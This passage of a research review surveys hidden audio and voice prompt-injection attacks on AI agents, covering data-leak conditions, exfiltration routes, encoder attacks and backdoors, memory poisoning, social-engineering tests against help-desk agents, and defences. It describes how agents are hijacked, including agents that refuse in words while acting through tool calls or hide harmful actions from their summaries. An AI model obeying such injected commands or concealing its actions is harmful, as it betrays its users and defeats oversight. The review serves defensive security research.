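Most research on hidden audio concerns the first two. The other three depend on what the owner has connected and what the developer permits. The same recording might be harmless on a kitchen speaker with no linked accounts and serious on a phone that can read and send messages.

The conditions need not all hold at once. An agent that saves a false instruction in its memory may act on it days later, in a session where it has more access. Wang and colleagues recommend that researchers record each step separately, from what the system perceived to whether it authorised the action and what resulted. They also cite cases in which a model refused a harmful request in its reply but carried it out through a tool call, so a refusal does not prove that an attack failed.

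### What a leak needs

To leak data, an agent needs access to private information, exposure to content that an attacker can influence, and a way to send information out. Willison (2025), the software developer who coined the term prompt injection, named this combination in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. He wrote mainly about agents that read text, but the reasoning also applies to sound.

An agent cannot leak data this way if it has no access to private data, cannot send anything out, or takes in only trusted content and so never receives the hostile command. Counting an agent's tools is a poor way to check whether it is vulnerable, because a single tool can combine private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. An email account, for example, holds private messages, accepts mail from anyone and can send mail.

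Untrusted content is especially hard to keep away from a voice agent. A developer can make a text agent ignore emails from strangers, but an open microphone picks up everyone in the room, and Liu and colleagues found that models often obey the wrong voice. An agent that listens to a room therefore already has one of the three ingredients, so its developer has to limit one of the other two or have someone check what the agent does.

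A rule for developers, Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), builds on Willison's idea. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injected instructions, Meta wants an agent to have at most two of three properties in one session:

- it processes untrusted input;
- it can reach sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change something or communicate with the outside.

If a task needs all three, a person should approve the agent's actions, or the agent should face some equally reliable check.

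Meta's rule covers commands that open a network better than Willison's list does. Turning on a guest network sends nothing out and involves no private data, so a voice agent that controls only a router looks safe by Willison's list. Under Meta's rule, the same agent has all three properties if its developer counts the router as a sensitive system.

Willison has collected dozens of text-based examples, many from well-known commercial products. The companies fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the outgoing channel rather than by making the model better at spotting false instructions. An owner who connects tools from several companies gets less protection, because none of those companies controls the combination.

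### How private data gets out

A text or chat message comes from the owner's account and can easily include a passcode or a link. The attack on the Doubao phone ended with such a message. It may stay among the owner's sent messages, where the owner could find it, unless the attacker also gets the agent to delete it.

Email can carry much more data, and an agent can look up the data before writing the message, as in the calendar attack by Chen and colleagues.

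A web request can leak data because the requested address can include information that the server's operator will see. Willison points out that loading an image is enough. An agent that can browse the web can therefore leak data even if it has no email or messaging tool. This route is easier to overlook because fetching a page looks like reading.

Developers can search outgoing requests for private data, but *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) describes a way around such filters. When an agent browses, the page it just read and what it knows about its user both influence which page it opens next. Someone who can observe those choices may be able to infer private information from them, even though no single request contains it. The paper covers web-browsing agents in general, not agents that take audio commands.

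An agent can leak data through links in two ways. It can show the user a link whose address contains private data, which leaks when the user clicks it. Or it can create a link that gives anyone who has it access to something, such as a document or a phone's live location. The second kind is harder for a filter to catch because the message contains only an ordinary-looking web address. It can also leak data for longer, since whoever has a live-location link can follow the phone's owner until the sharing expires or the owner notices and turns it off.

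Spoken replies can leak data in a way that text agents cannot. If an assistant reads out a message near an attacker's microphone, the attacker gets the data without the assistant using any sending tool, as Yan and colleagues showed with the phone on a table. This works only as far as the voice carries, and the owner may hear it too.

A phone call, such as the one Esposito and colleagues got an Echo to make, can carry data any distance. *Using Inaudible Audio and Voice Assistants to Transmit Sensitive Data over Telephony* (2020) describes using inaudible sound and a call to send data out over the assistant's phone line. Security software that monitors a company's internet traffic would probably miss data sent this way.

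### Changed connections

The most direct way to open a network is to let new devices connect, and some owners can already do this by voice. The router manufacturer TP-Link lets owners of compatible models use Alexa to switch on the guest network or WPS (Wi-Fi Protected Setup), which briefly allows a nearby device to join without the password. The owner first has to enable the feature in the Alexa app and link a TP-Link account. TP-Link's instructions, updated in April 2026, do not mention a PIN or a confirmation for either command.

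Turning on WPS is more serious than turning on a guest network. A guest network normally has its own password, so switching it on helps an attacker only if the owner set it up without one or the attacker already knows it. WPS lets a device join without the password, but the attacker's device has to be within Wi-Fi range while pairing is open.

ASUS, another router manufacturer, has published a longer list of Alexa commands. One turns on the guest network for three hours unless the user chooses another period. Others start WPS pairing, restart the router or report how many devices are online.

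Some of these commands no longer work on all routers. According to ASUS, the guest-network commands work only on older router software. Amazon's *Deprecated Features* shows that Amazon closed Alexa's dedicated interface for network equipment on April 1, 2024. ASUS owners lost the commands that paused Wi-Fi or blocked a particular device, but not the one that pairs a new device. Voice control of routers is still possible through Alexa's general-purpose controls, which Amazon tells developers to use instead.

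Bluetooth is another way in, as Esposito and colleagues showed in their household tests.

### Revealed and reset credentials

An attacker can also get the guest network's password from the assistant. Google's instructions, unlike TP-Link's, describe turning on the guest network only through the app. According to Google's *Create, edit & share a Guest Wi-Fi network*, people with Nest Wifi or Google Wifi can ask aloud for the guest password, except in Finland, Portugal, Hong Kong and the Philippines. Google's smart displays can also show the password on screen unless the owner hides it.

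The damage would be limited. Google keeps the guest network separate from the main one, and guests can reach only the devices the owner has chosen to share, such as a television, speaker or printer. The attacker would also have to hear the reply and be within range of the Wi-Fi, and someone in that position could often get the password by asking the household.

Passwords to email or company accounts matter more, because an attacker can use them from anywhere. If an assistant reveals a password, the owner may not notice, and the attacker can use it until somebody changes it. If the assistant resets the password to one the attacker chose, the owner is locked out and will probably find out at the next login. A one-time passcode expires within minutes, but the attacker may use it to get into an account before then.

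### Downloaded software

A downloaded file does nothing until something runs it. Chen and colleagues counted a correct download as a success, so their tests do not show that a hidden command can install working malware.

Whether the malicious file then runs depends on the device and the agent. Phones usually ask their owner before installing an app from an unknown source, but an agent that can run commands on a computer may be able to open the file itself. If the agent works on a rented cloud computer, the malware would first threaten the files and accounts on that machine and would not automatically reach the owner's home network.

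### What voice agents allow a caller to do

Help-desk agents combine several of these powers. In *Aegis*, Li, Chen and Wei (2026) built simulated voice agents for a bank, a company's IT support desk and a logistics firm. The IT agent could reset passwords, install software and run commands on company systems.

GPT-4o played the attacker. It called the agents posing as, for example, an impatient customer or a company insider, and had up to ten turns to persuade them. The team tested seven models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba's Qwen family, with 50 attempts per model in each scenario. GPT-4o also judged from the transcripts whether the agent had complied.

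The team ran the tests twice, once with an agent that could read the customer or employee records directly and once with an agent that could only query an intermediate layer, which returned results without showing the records. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates among the seven models.

| What the attacker tried to do | Agent reads records directly | Agent can only send queries |
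|---|---|---|
| Get past the identity check | 9.2% to 18.0% | 0% |
| Extract private data | 13.6% to 27.8% | 0% |
| Gain extra privileges | 6.4% to 27.8% | 3.2% to 14.8% |
| Plant false information or instructions | 3.6% to 18.8% | 7.2% to 15.2% |

A fifth scenario, wasting the agent's time, had much higher rates, but it included getting the agent to tell jokes or help with homework, so its rates are weak evidence about security.

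When the agent had direct access to records, identity checks and the protection of private data depended on the model's judgement. An agent that has the correct security answer can still accept a wrong one from a persuasive caller, or read out the record. It cannot reveal a record it never receives. With direct access removed, no attack succeeded on any of the seven models in either scenario. This is strong evidence that the restriction worked, although zero successes in 50 attempts on a single model could be luck.

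The restriction was less effective against callers who asked the agent to do something it should not. These attackers already had valid login details, so the identity check did not stop them. The rate at which they gained extra privileges fell for every model but did not reach zero. The rate at which they planted false information rose for the five OpenAI and Google models and fell for the two Qwen models. According to OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a valid credential might give access to a system but does not establish which actions are authorised.

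The agents may have been easier to persuade because Li and colleagues told them never to refuse help or send callers elsewhere for basic requests. A cautious company would probably write stricter rules. But people were better than GPT-4o at getting past the identity check. When three volunteers played the attacker against agents with direct access, they succeeded in 13.6% to 22.0% of attempts. Some published rates, such as 10.4%, are impossible with 50 attempts, so the team presumably averaged over further runs. Small differences between models deserve little weight.

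Each attacker spoke openly as the only caller on the line, so the results show weak authorisation, not that a hidden voice could get the same treatment. They are relevant to one kind of hidden attack, in which a third party adds a command after the real customer has logged in. Like the attacker in the privilege tests, that third party benefits from a valid login. But GPT-4o had ten turns to persuade the system, while a hidden command would usually have to work the first time.

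### Which conditions researchers have met together

| Demonstration | How the command arrived | What happened | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues: phone on a table | Inaudible vibration, through a real phone's microphone | The phone read out a text message and a hidden microphone recorded it | The assistants date from 2020 or earlier |
| Liu and colleagues: Doubao phone | Barely audible sound, through a real phone's microphone | The phone sent its live location to the attacker | A single case, with no success rate |
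| Chen and colleagues: calendar | Altered audio file | The model read calendar entries and emailed them | No microphone and no owner who might notice; the researchers supplied the tools |
| Esposito and colleagues: Bluetooth | Ordinary, audible voice | A researcher's device paired with the speaker and reconnected from outside | The command was not hidden |
| Li and colleagues: company agents | Open conversation | Agents disclosed data and granted extra privileges | No hidden sound; simulated companies |

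Researchers have met all five conditions for a leak together at least twice on real phones, so hidden sound can cause one. Neither demonstration shows how often the attack would succeed against an owner unaware of the experiment.

None of the studies cited here tried a hidden command on a router, though TP-Link and ASUS document voice commands that let new devices onto a network. Zhang and colleagues used an inaudible command to turn on airplane mode, which closed connections rather than opening them. Esposito and colleagues set up a lasting Bluetooth connection, but they needed an audible voice to do it.

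*Acoustic Cybersecurity* (2023) comes closest to a full demonstration. In one of its remote access scenarios, an Echo Dot responds to an inaudible command in a YouTube video. That would let an attacker control a speaker from a distance, but getting an outsider's device or software onto the network behind the speaker is a separate step. None of the work cited here contains a complete demonstration, though one may exist elsewhere. Wang and colleagues' survey of October 2026 likewise found that researchers had not sufficiently evaluated attacks that start with speech and end in actions with real consequences.

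The fifth condition, that nobody stops the attack, is the least studied in research on sound. Neither Chen and colleagues' tests nor Liu and colleagues' benchmark included an owner who might intervene. The best evidence comes from agents that work with text and screens. For *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it. In one scenario, a user asked for urgent emails, and the hijacked agent marked an important one as read and left it out of its summary.

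The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The competitors could read the conversation in advance and knew which action to trigger. A stranger with a loudspeaker would find it much harder to learn either. But the rates include every failed experiment, so an attacker who tested a command privately first could succeed more often.

Dziemian and colleagues note that users tend to look only at an agent's final answer because the record of its tool calls is long and complicated. Someone talking to a smart speaker or driving a car has even less chance to check, since they may have no record in view.

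### A worked example with invented figures

Because all the conditions have to hold, the chance of harm is a product:

P(harm) = P(received) × P(obeyed | received) × P(able | obeyed) × P(not stopped | able)

The vertical bar means "given that", so each probability applies only to the cases that passed the previous step. "Able" combines the third and fourth conditions, having something valuable in reach and a tool that can act on it.

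The following figures are invented and do not estimate any real product's risk. Suppose that a device receives the command 60% of the time, obeys 70% of the commands it receives, and has the necessary access and tools in 90% of those cases. Suppose also that nobody stops it half the time:

0.6 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.189

Now the developer adds a confirmation step, which lets only 5% of the false orders through:

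0.6 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.05 ≈ 0.019

An attacker who wants one particular person's data would succeed about one time in five without the confirmation step and one time in 53 with it.

For a broadcast that reaches 1,000 devices, the average number of victims falls from 189 to 19, but an attacker who does not care who the victims are still gets some. Because 378 of the devices reach the last step, that step would have to let through fewer than one false order in 378 to bring the average below one.

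The confirmation step also makes the broadcast easier to discover. About 359 of those 378 devices would ask their owners to approve something they never requested. Most people might dismiss this as a glitch, but a few complaints are enough for a company to investigate.

These are averages, and a real broadcast could do much better or worse. Zhang and colleagues found that two devices of the same model responded alike to inaudible commands, so a recording may work on most speakers of a popular model or fail on nearly all of them.

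An attacker can raise the chance of success by repeating the attempt. If the attempts were independent, five against one device would succeed at least once with probability 1 − (1 − 0.189)⁵ ≈ 0.65 without the confirmation step and about 0.09 with it. The second figure is probably too high, because an owner who gets five unexpected requests in a row is more likely to become suspicious.

Filling in the formula with the published success rates would be a mistake. The rates in Liu and colleagues' benchmark already cover hearing the order, obeying it and calling a simulated tool, so multiplying one of them by a separate obedience rate would count obedience twice. The formula also needs each rate to come from the same system, and Li and colleagues' rates come from other models and from callers who were not hiding. Chen and colleagues measured each rate on the same system, but only for the three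 steps of a tool call.

The 5% in the example also depends on the owner having to touch a screen to approve the action. If a spoken "yes" is enough, the broadcast can include one, as Esposito and colleagues did with the Echo, and the figure could rise most of the way back to 50%.

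## Which parts of a speech system are most exposed?

The most exposed part is the step where the system decides whether to carry out a request it has understood. Many speech agents have no separate check there, so a hidden command that gets past the earlier parts often succeeds. Latif, Sandu and colleagues (2026) compared nine research systems in *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* and found that none had an explicit way to decide whether to act or whom to follow. Microphones and audio encoders have weaknesses too, but exploiting them usually requires suitable hardware or access to a model's parameters.

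### The path from sound to action

Wang and colleagues trace sound through a system with a framework they call the Acoustic Sensing-to-Action model. Four of its six areas lie on the path that a request takes:

- capturing and processing the sound;
- working out where it came from and what authority it has;
- combining it with memory and reasoning about it;
- calling tools and acting.

The other two affect every step. They are the division of work between the device and remote servers, and the changes developers make to a model, such as shrinking it, before putting it in a product.

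Whether a speech system should obey a command depends on who is speaking, whom they are addressing and what they are allowed to order. A guest may tell a smart speaker to unlock the door without being allowed to give that order. The owner is allowed to give it, but may be asking the guest to unlock the door. A voice in a podcast is not addressing anyone in the house.

Wang and colleagues define a security failure as a wrong guess about the speaker or the addressee that leads the system's rule to allow an action it would otherwise refuse. This definition assumes that the rule itself is sound. In the *Light Commands* tests, smart speakers could recognise a voice as unfamiliar and still let it unlock a door. Their definition excludes this case because the guess was correct and the problem was an overly permissive rule.

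### Microphone, wake word and session window

The microphone picks up any signal that reaches it, including the ultrasonic signals and laser beams that older assistants processed as speech. The evidence is strong because it comes from real devices, but Wang and colleagues note that an attack's success depends on the device, the calibration and how the attacker delivers the signal. Only the device maker can change the microphone or its housing, but an owner can mute or move the device.

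A wake word keeps out most ordinary sound, but synthetic voices have passed for the owner's, and the wake word offers no protection once a session is open. Exposure therefore depends more on how long the session lasts than on the wake word. A smart speaker may listen for a few seconds after a request, while a meeting assistant listens to the whole call.

During a session, some systems try to tell whether each remark was meant for them. Early detectors had equal error rates of 9% to 20%, according to Latif and colleagues. This is the share of remarks meant for someone else that the detectors accepted, and also the share of remarks meant for the device that they rejected, when tuned so that the two rates matched.

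Extra microphones help because they show where a voice comes from. In a test on smart-glasses recordings, one model rejected 93.9% of side conversations with the extra microphones, up from 85.4% without them. The people in those recordings were not trying to fool anyone, so a deliberate attacker would probably get through more often. Device makers can add microphones, and application builders decide how long a session lasts.

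A system also has to avoid acting too early. Xu and colleagues distinguish noticing that speech has stopped from having enough evidence to act. If a system treats the two as the same, a stranger's last few words may determine what it does.

### The audio encoder

An attacker who can control the encoder's output can control what the language model receives as audio input. Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, did this without using the language model's parameters. Their target, Qwen2-Audio, contains the encoder from Whisper, a speech recogniser with published parameters.

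The researchers first ran a synthetic voice speaking a command through the encoder and saved the output. Then they searched for one faint sound that, when added to any recording, would bring the encoder's output close to the saved one. The language model would then receive roughly the same input as if someone had spoken the command.

The tests used three phrases, including a wake phrase and a request to unlock a door, and 1,000 recordings from each of three speech collections. Average success ranged from 72.8% to 92.6%. A trial counted as a success only if the model's transcript matched the phrase exactly. This is a strict test of transcription, but it does not show whether the model would have acted on the phrase.

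Many products reuse the same open encoders, so one weakness may affect all of them. Even if a company keeps its language model secret, an attacker can download the published encoder it uses and prepare a recording without using the product. Ziv and colleagues make this argument but tested only Qwen2-Audio. In the closest test across models, Chen and colleagues tuned recordings on one model and had partial success attacking Voxtral-Small, which shared only its encoder with that model.

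Tests on speech recognisers suggest that an attack's success depends heavily on the design of the model used to prepare it. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) reports four attacks built on recognisers of other designs, which raised Whisper-small's word error rate by an average of only 0.33 to 0.54 percentage points, from about 4% on clean speech. But in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, recordings tuned on Whisper-small also disrupted smaller and larger Whisper models and two recognisers of a different design. The two studies also used different attack methods, and both measured only transcription errors.

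A shared encoder can also carry a backdoor planted before its release. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger, and anyone who tampers with a model's training can add one. *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (2025) reports that the audio encoder was the only component that could fully sustain a backdoor in both transcription and emotion recognition, but that a compromised encoder passed the backdoor on through the rest of the system only in emotion recognition.

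Only the model developer can repair an encoder, and the repair is probably slow. The language model has learned to interpret that encoder's output, so replacing the encoder would require retraining at least the part that connects the two. An application builder who rents a model may not know which encoder it contains.

### Telling the user's orders from other speech

Once the words reach the language model, it has to determine whether they are an order from its user. Zhang, Hu and Sun (2026) tested this with ordinary, audible speech in VGBench, the test presented in *Do Audio LLMs Listen Before They Act?* It includes 400 pairs of recordings that contain the same order. In one, the person who started the conversation gives the order close to the microphone. In the other, a different voice gives it from farther away after a short pause, and the model should stay silent.

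| Model | Chose the right tool for the user's order | Stayed silent after the bystander's order |
|---|---|---|
| Step-Audio-R1.1 | 96% | 1% |
| Nemotron-Omni | 84% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80% | 7% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 77% | 1% |
| Kimi-Audio | 53% | 14% |

A sixth model, Audio Flamingo 3, never stayed silent, but it wrote its tool calls in a format that the test did not accept. Models that failed to stay silent did not necessarily obey, since some may have replied in words. The test used synthetic voices, and its rule is strict, because it also forbids the owner to give orders from across the room. Even so, Step-Audio almost always understood the order but almost never took into account where it came from.

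Latif and colleagues found that a model may have the information it needs and fail to use it. They gave Qwen2-Audio recordings of people talking to each other, not to the assistant. On its own, the model made a tool call in 41.2% of cases. The researchers then asked the same model whether each remark was meant for the assistant, and passed its answer and other evidence to a separate program that decided whether to act. The rate of tool calls fell to 7.9%, but the system interrupted with a question in roughly a third of the conversations.

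When the researchers withheld information about whom the person was addressing, the rate rose to 33.8%. Confidence in the transcript made much less difference, and a rule that used only that confidence still acted on 36.5% of the side conversations.

A simple limit explains why. The system should act only if someone meant the order for it, that person may give it, and the system heard it correctly. So:

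P(should act) ≤ the smallest of P(addressed), P(entitled) and P(heard correctly)

A system that is 99% sure of the words but only 60% sure that anyone was talking to it can be at most 60% sure that it should act. Being 95% sure of each of three such conditions may not be enough, because if they are independent, the chance that all three hold is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86. With the penalties that Latif and colleagues assume, a system should act without asking if it is at least 85% sure and the penalty for a mistake is low. If that penalty is ten times as large, it should be 97% sure.

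These tests let the recognised owner order anything, so they do not cover what each person is allowed to do. That is hard to decide even when the system knows who is speaking. In MSI-Bench, the strongest models still made wrong decisions about authority and secrets when every speaker was labelled. Recognising a voice is also unreliable. Liu and colleagues chose not to rely on stored voiceprints, because many agents serve visitors or several people and an attacker can imitate a voice.

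Model developers can improve this part through training. Once trained on similar examples, Qwen3-Omni stayed silent after 91.3% of the bystander orders in pairs it had not seen. Application builders can add a separate check, as Latif and colleagues did.

### Memory

An agent with long-term memory saves notes about its user, such as preferences, and loads the relevant ones in later conversations. If a hidden command gets the agent to save a false note, that note can affect later conversations without the attacker having to reach the agent again.

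Researchers have demonstrated false-memory attacks mainly on agents that read text. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) studied how a document, web page or code repository can make an assistant save an invented fact about its user. The invented fact can stay inactive and then influence several later conversations.

*When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) describes how such an attack leads to a data leak. A user asks an agent a harmless question about a text, image or PDF that contains a hidden rule, and the agent saves the rule as if the user had asked for it. When the user later asks for something else, such as a new calendar event, the agent gives away personal information while carrying out the request.

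In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), attacks on two agents succeeded 50.46% of the time on average. Agents that saved and reused notes more freely were easier to attack. Commercial assistants are also exposed. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) describes how an injected instruction can enter the saved information of Google's Gemini and affect separate sessions.

None of these studies used sound, and Wang and colleagues found that researchers have rarely tested memory attacks on audio agents. The closest result is the 2023 attack on PandaGPT, in which a doctored recording planted an instruction that lasted for the rest of the conversation.

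The problem could be worse with sound, because a written note does not preserve the speaker's voice. If a television says that the user wants all messages copied to a new address, the agent may save this as the user's wish, and a later check could not use the voice to tell who spoke. But the command has to get the agent to save the note, and that extra step can fail.

Application builders can store the source of each note and block actions triggered by notes from unidentified voices. Users can delete false notes if the product shows them what it has saved.

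### Tool permissions

Wang and colleagues found that existing controls on agents' actions rarely check where the sound came from, who the speaker was talking to or what the speaker is allowed to order. By the time a request reaches a tool, the system may have lost the information it needs to recognize that it should refuse.

The evidence of exposure is strong but comes mostly from simulated tools, as in Chen and colleagues' calendar test. They found that models were usually easier to hijack with a ready-made tool call than with an ordinary sentence asking for the same thing. They blame training that puts too much weight on structured output, and only model developers can change that training.

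Application builders have the most control here because they choose which functions exist and when a person must approve their use. Users choose which accounts to connect. Restrictions on functions and accounts work however the command got in.

### The link between device and cloud

Many products process speech partly on the device and partly on a remote server. Compressing the audio on its way to the server does not always destroy an adversarial signal. *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (2026) describes recordings built to survive the compression used by messaging apps, streaming services and internet calls. The attacker needs the parameters of both the target model and the compression software used to prepare the recording.

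Wang and colleagues found little testing on audio agents of two other risks in the link between device and server. If the connection fails, the device may switch to a local model with different rules, and a command that the server would refuse might succeed. Some devices send the encoder's numbers to the server instead of the recording, and those numbers may still reveal who was speaking.

Shrinking a model to fit on a phone can change how secure it is, so tests of the original may not apply to the version people use. Device makers and application builders have to deal with this because owners generally cannot see where the system processed a request.

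### Is the weakest point hearing or authorising?

Some hidden commands work only because machines hear sound differently from people, which is the case for treating the microphone and the encoder as the most exposed parts. A perfect microphone and a perfectly robust encoder would stop these commands, which include ultrasonic commands and adversarial audio, but not a voice from the television, an order in a foreign language or a bystander's remark. Better hearing could even increase the risk, because in Liu and colleagues' tests the models that understood their users best also tended to obey more hidden commands.

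Even the encoder attack by Ziv and colleagues, which makes the model detect a command that nobody spoke, works only if the model treats that command as coming from its user. A reliable check on who is making a request and whether they are allowed to make it would stop many attacks, however the command enters the system.

Chen and colleagues' AudioHijack recordings need not contain a second voice, so a check on the speaker might detect only the user. A check on the tool call could still catch an email sent when the user asked only for a summary. The system therefore has to compare the action with the user's request as well as identify the voice.

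An attacker might also forge the evidence that such a check uses. If the encoder that the attacker can steer also supplies the estimate of who is speaking and to whom, the same attack could corrupt that estimate. Latif and colleagues tried a separate detector, but it takes part of its input from a Whisper encoder. They tested it on ordinary conversations, so its performance against adversarial audio is unknown.

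The most important weakness is the step where a system decides whether a command it heard is authorised, because commands from almost every source have to pass through it. The encoder comes next, since it is the most likely way around a good authorisation check and many products use the same one. The microphone matters most for devices that strangers can get close to. Memory may prove as important as the encoder, but there is too little evidence from audio attacks to tell.

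### Exposure by deployment

The table below rates six kinds of product on roughly the three properties in Meta's rule for agents. The ratings are rough judgements based on typical features, and any one product may differ. Self-hosted agents look most exposed, because they may open audio that nobody has checked and their owners decide how much access they get. A telephone help desk can reduce its exposure by letting the agent query records without reading them, which stopped the data theft in Li and colleagues' simulations.

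| Deployment | Untrusted sound | Private data | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting assistant | High: everyone on the call, for its whole length | High: conversations and linked business records | Medium to high: updates records, drafts messages, adds calendar events |
| Phone agent | Medium: sound near the phone during a session, and recordings the user opens | High: messages, photos, location and accounts | High: operates apps and sends messages |
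| Smart speaker | High: visitors, television and its own loudspeaker, mostly after the wake word | Medium: calendar, contacts and shopping account | Medium to high: calls, purchases and, in some homes, door locks |
| Telephone help desk | High: callers are strangers, and other voices may be on the line | High if the agent reads customer records, lower if it can only query them | Medium to high: changes accounts and may reset passwords |
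| Self-hosted agent | High: audio from messages and web pages, sometimes with nobody listening | Depends on the owner, often high | Depends on the owner, often high |
| Car | Medium: passengers, radio and phone calls | Medium: contacts, destinations and saved preferences | Medium: navigation and calls, and in some cars the doors |

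## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

Limits on what an assistant may do protect against more kinds of hidden command than detectors do. If an assistant can email only addresses that its owner has approved, it matters much less whether a false order arrived by ultrasound, in a doctored recording or from a television. Detectors can be very accurate against the attacks they were designed for, but each covers only some routes, and several interfere with harmless use. However, researchers have tested most of these limits on agents that work with text, which weakens the case for using them in speech assistants.

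Every defence has some drawback in use, and voice agents are already unreliable. Xu and colleagues cite a benchmark of 278 customer-service tasks in retail, air travel and telecoms. Agents that process sound directly completed 31% to 51% of the tasks on the first attempt with clean speech, and 26% to 38% in realistic conditions. A defence that also blocks harmless requests lowers those rates further.

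### Keeping ultrasound out

The most direct defence is a microphone that does not respond to ultrasound. For microphones already in use, *DolphinAttack* proposed an extra circuit that recovers the hidden command from the ultrasound and subtracts it from the recording. Ordinary speech would pass unchanged because it has no matching signal in the ultrasonic range. *MetaGuardian* adds a passive structure to the device's casing that filters out sound between 16 and 40 kilohertz. Both require hardware changes. The extra circuit works only against ultrasound, while *MetaGuardian* is also designed to disrupt adversarial audio and laser attacks. *MetaGuardian* would not stop a command spoken in an ordinary voice, because it lets normal speech through.

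Software can also detect ultrasonic commands using the microphones a device already has. Ultrasound fades faster than speech and bends less around objects, so microphones on different sides of a device receive very unequal amounts of an ultrasonic command but similar amounts of a human voice. *EarArray* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2021) compared these levels and detected inaudible commands with 99% accuracy on a mock-up of a smart speaker with five microphones. On a mock-up of a phone with three, accuracy stayed above 96.8%. It fell to 91.1% in the hardest case, when two sources played the command at once, and the system missed about one attack in seven.

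The team had to build mock-ups because commercial devices did not let outside apps record each microphone separately. Only the maker of the device or the assistant could install such a check. The check might work less well on existing smart speakers, because most have all their microphones on the top surface, while the mock-up had four of its five around the sides.

*MicGuard* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes software designed to detect commands sent by laser and electromagnetic interference as well as ultrasound. It first checks the recording for traces of the high tone or pulsing light that carried the command. It then measures how disordered the recording's mix of frequencies is compared with normal speech. The team trained it only on ordinary speech, using about 2,400 samples. This is an advantage because nobody can collect examples of every attack in advance.

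MicGuard's average area under the curve was 98.8% across 16 devices, from iPhones to bare microphone sensors. This is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless sound, so 100% is perfect and 50% is guessing. MicGuard let through 0.60% of the injected commands and refused 0.90% of the genuine ones. At that rate, someone who gives 20 commands a day would have one refused about every six days. Loud background speech reduced the area under the curve to 95.9%. On a Huawei P40 phone, the check took 0.23 seconds.

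The MicGuard team argues that even an attacker who knew the system in full would leave traces, but this claim does not come from a test. The software also does not detect attacks at ordinary frequencies, such as a replayed voice or a doctored recording.

Detectors may also work much less well on devices their designers did not test. *A Portable and Stealthy Inaudible Voice Attack Based on Acoustic Metamaterials*, a 2025 paper on a new ultrasonic attack, describes a replication of an older detector, LipRead. In a quiet laboratory, LipRead succeeded more than 90% of the time on five phones, including the iPhone 12 and 13, but less than 63.3% of the time on four others, including the iPhone 14 Pro and two Google Pixels. The team was promoting an attack, so it had a reason to look for weaknesses in detectors, but the variation fits earlier findings about microphones. MicGuard and NormDetect,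 a software detector that Li, Ji and colleagues present in *Learning Normality is Enough*, are meant to avoid this problem by learning what normal speech is like instead of how one phone responds to an attack.

A detector protects the owner only if the system waits for its result. *SUAD* (2025) points out that with MicGuard and similar tools, the command may already have run when the alert appears. Other systems disable the microphone when they detect an attack, which stops the command but might let anyone with an ultrasonic loudspeaker disable the assistant. It makes more sense to delay the tool call until the check finishes, because a quarter of a second matters little before an action such as unlocking a door.

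### Distorting a recording to see whether the output changes

*WaveGuard* (2021) detects adversarial audio by making a slightly distorted copy of a recording, transcribing both versions and comparing the transcripts. Ordinary speech survives mild distortion, so its transcripts match. Adversarial audio tends to be more fragile, so a large difference between the transcripts makes a recording suspicious.

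WaveGuard reliably detected attacks on speech recognisers. In tests, an attacker with complete knowledge of the defence could easily get around simple distortions by making inaudible changes. Distortions that reduce a recording to the features people hear, and then rebuild it, were harder to get around because the attacker had to make the changes loud enough to hear.

The method worked poorly when Chen and colleagues adapted it to audio-language models and tested it on their AudioHijack recordings. These models write free answers instead of transcripts, so comparing two outputs letter by letter is not very informative. The team instead compared the probabilities the model gave to its possible next words. With all four distortions they tried, the area under the curve was below 0.6, where guessing would score 0.5. They suggest that the distortions did not remove the imitation echo that carries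 the attack, and that the probabilities are too unstable to be a good signal.

Hiding part of the recording from the model worked better, with an area under the curve of 0.71 to 0.85. When the team set the detector to have equal rates of false alarms and missed attacks, those rates were between 21% and 36%, and few users would keep a service that rejected a fifth of their harmless recordings.

Another option is to clean every recording without trying to identify the bad ones. AudioPure, one of the methods Wang and colleagues survey, rebuilds the sound before a model receives it. Researchers have tested this kind of cleaning mostly on speech recognition and sound classification. An audio-language model needs more of the signal, and cleaning may remove the background noise or tone of voice that the user is asking about.

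### Separating and comparing voices

Against an order played over the owner's speech, a system can try to separate the voices. Liu and colleagues built a defence of this kind, called CADV, which works in three steps:

1. It splits the sound into a main track and a secondary track, and ignores the secondary one if it is very faint.
2. It turns each voice into a numerical profile and measures how alike the two are.
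3. It transcribes the secondary track to find out whether it contains a meaningful instruction or only something like laughter.

CADV blocks the request only if the secondary track is loud enough, comes from a different speaker and contains meaningful words. It does not need a stored recording of the owner's voice. The table gives attack success rates averaged over the 11 models in the team's benchmark.

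| How the team disguised the order | Without CADV | With CADV |
|---|---|---|
| Ultrasonic | 81.55% | 33.95% |
| Distorted into pulses | 75.50% | 25.09% |
| Foreign language | 72.36% | 29.00% |
| Very high-pitched | 70.55% | 2.32% |
| Dialect | 56.18% | 18.82% |
| Noise-like texture | 48.95% | 6.18% |
| Speeded up | 42.32% | 20.36% |
| Scrambled frequencies | 32.95% | 2.32% |
| Inverted frequencies | 7.59% | 0.68% |
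| Whisper | 5.77% | 0.55% |

CADV cut the average success rate across the ten disguises from 49.4% to 13.9%. It stopped almost all the very high-pitched commands, but a third of the ultrasonic ones still worked, which is hard to reconcile with the team's statement that CADV detects ultrasonic attacks especially well. The 29% success rate for foreign speech may matter more in practice, because that attack needs only a synthetic voice and an ordinary loudspeaker.

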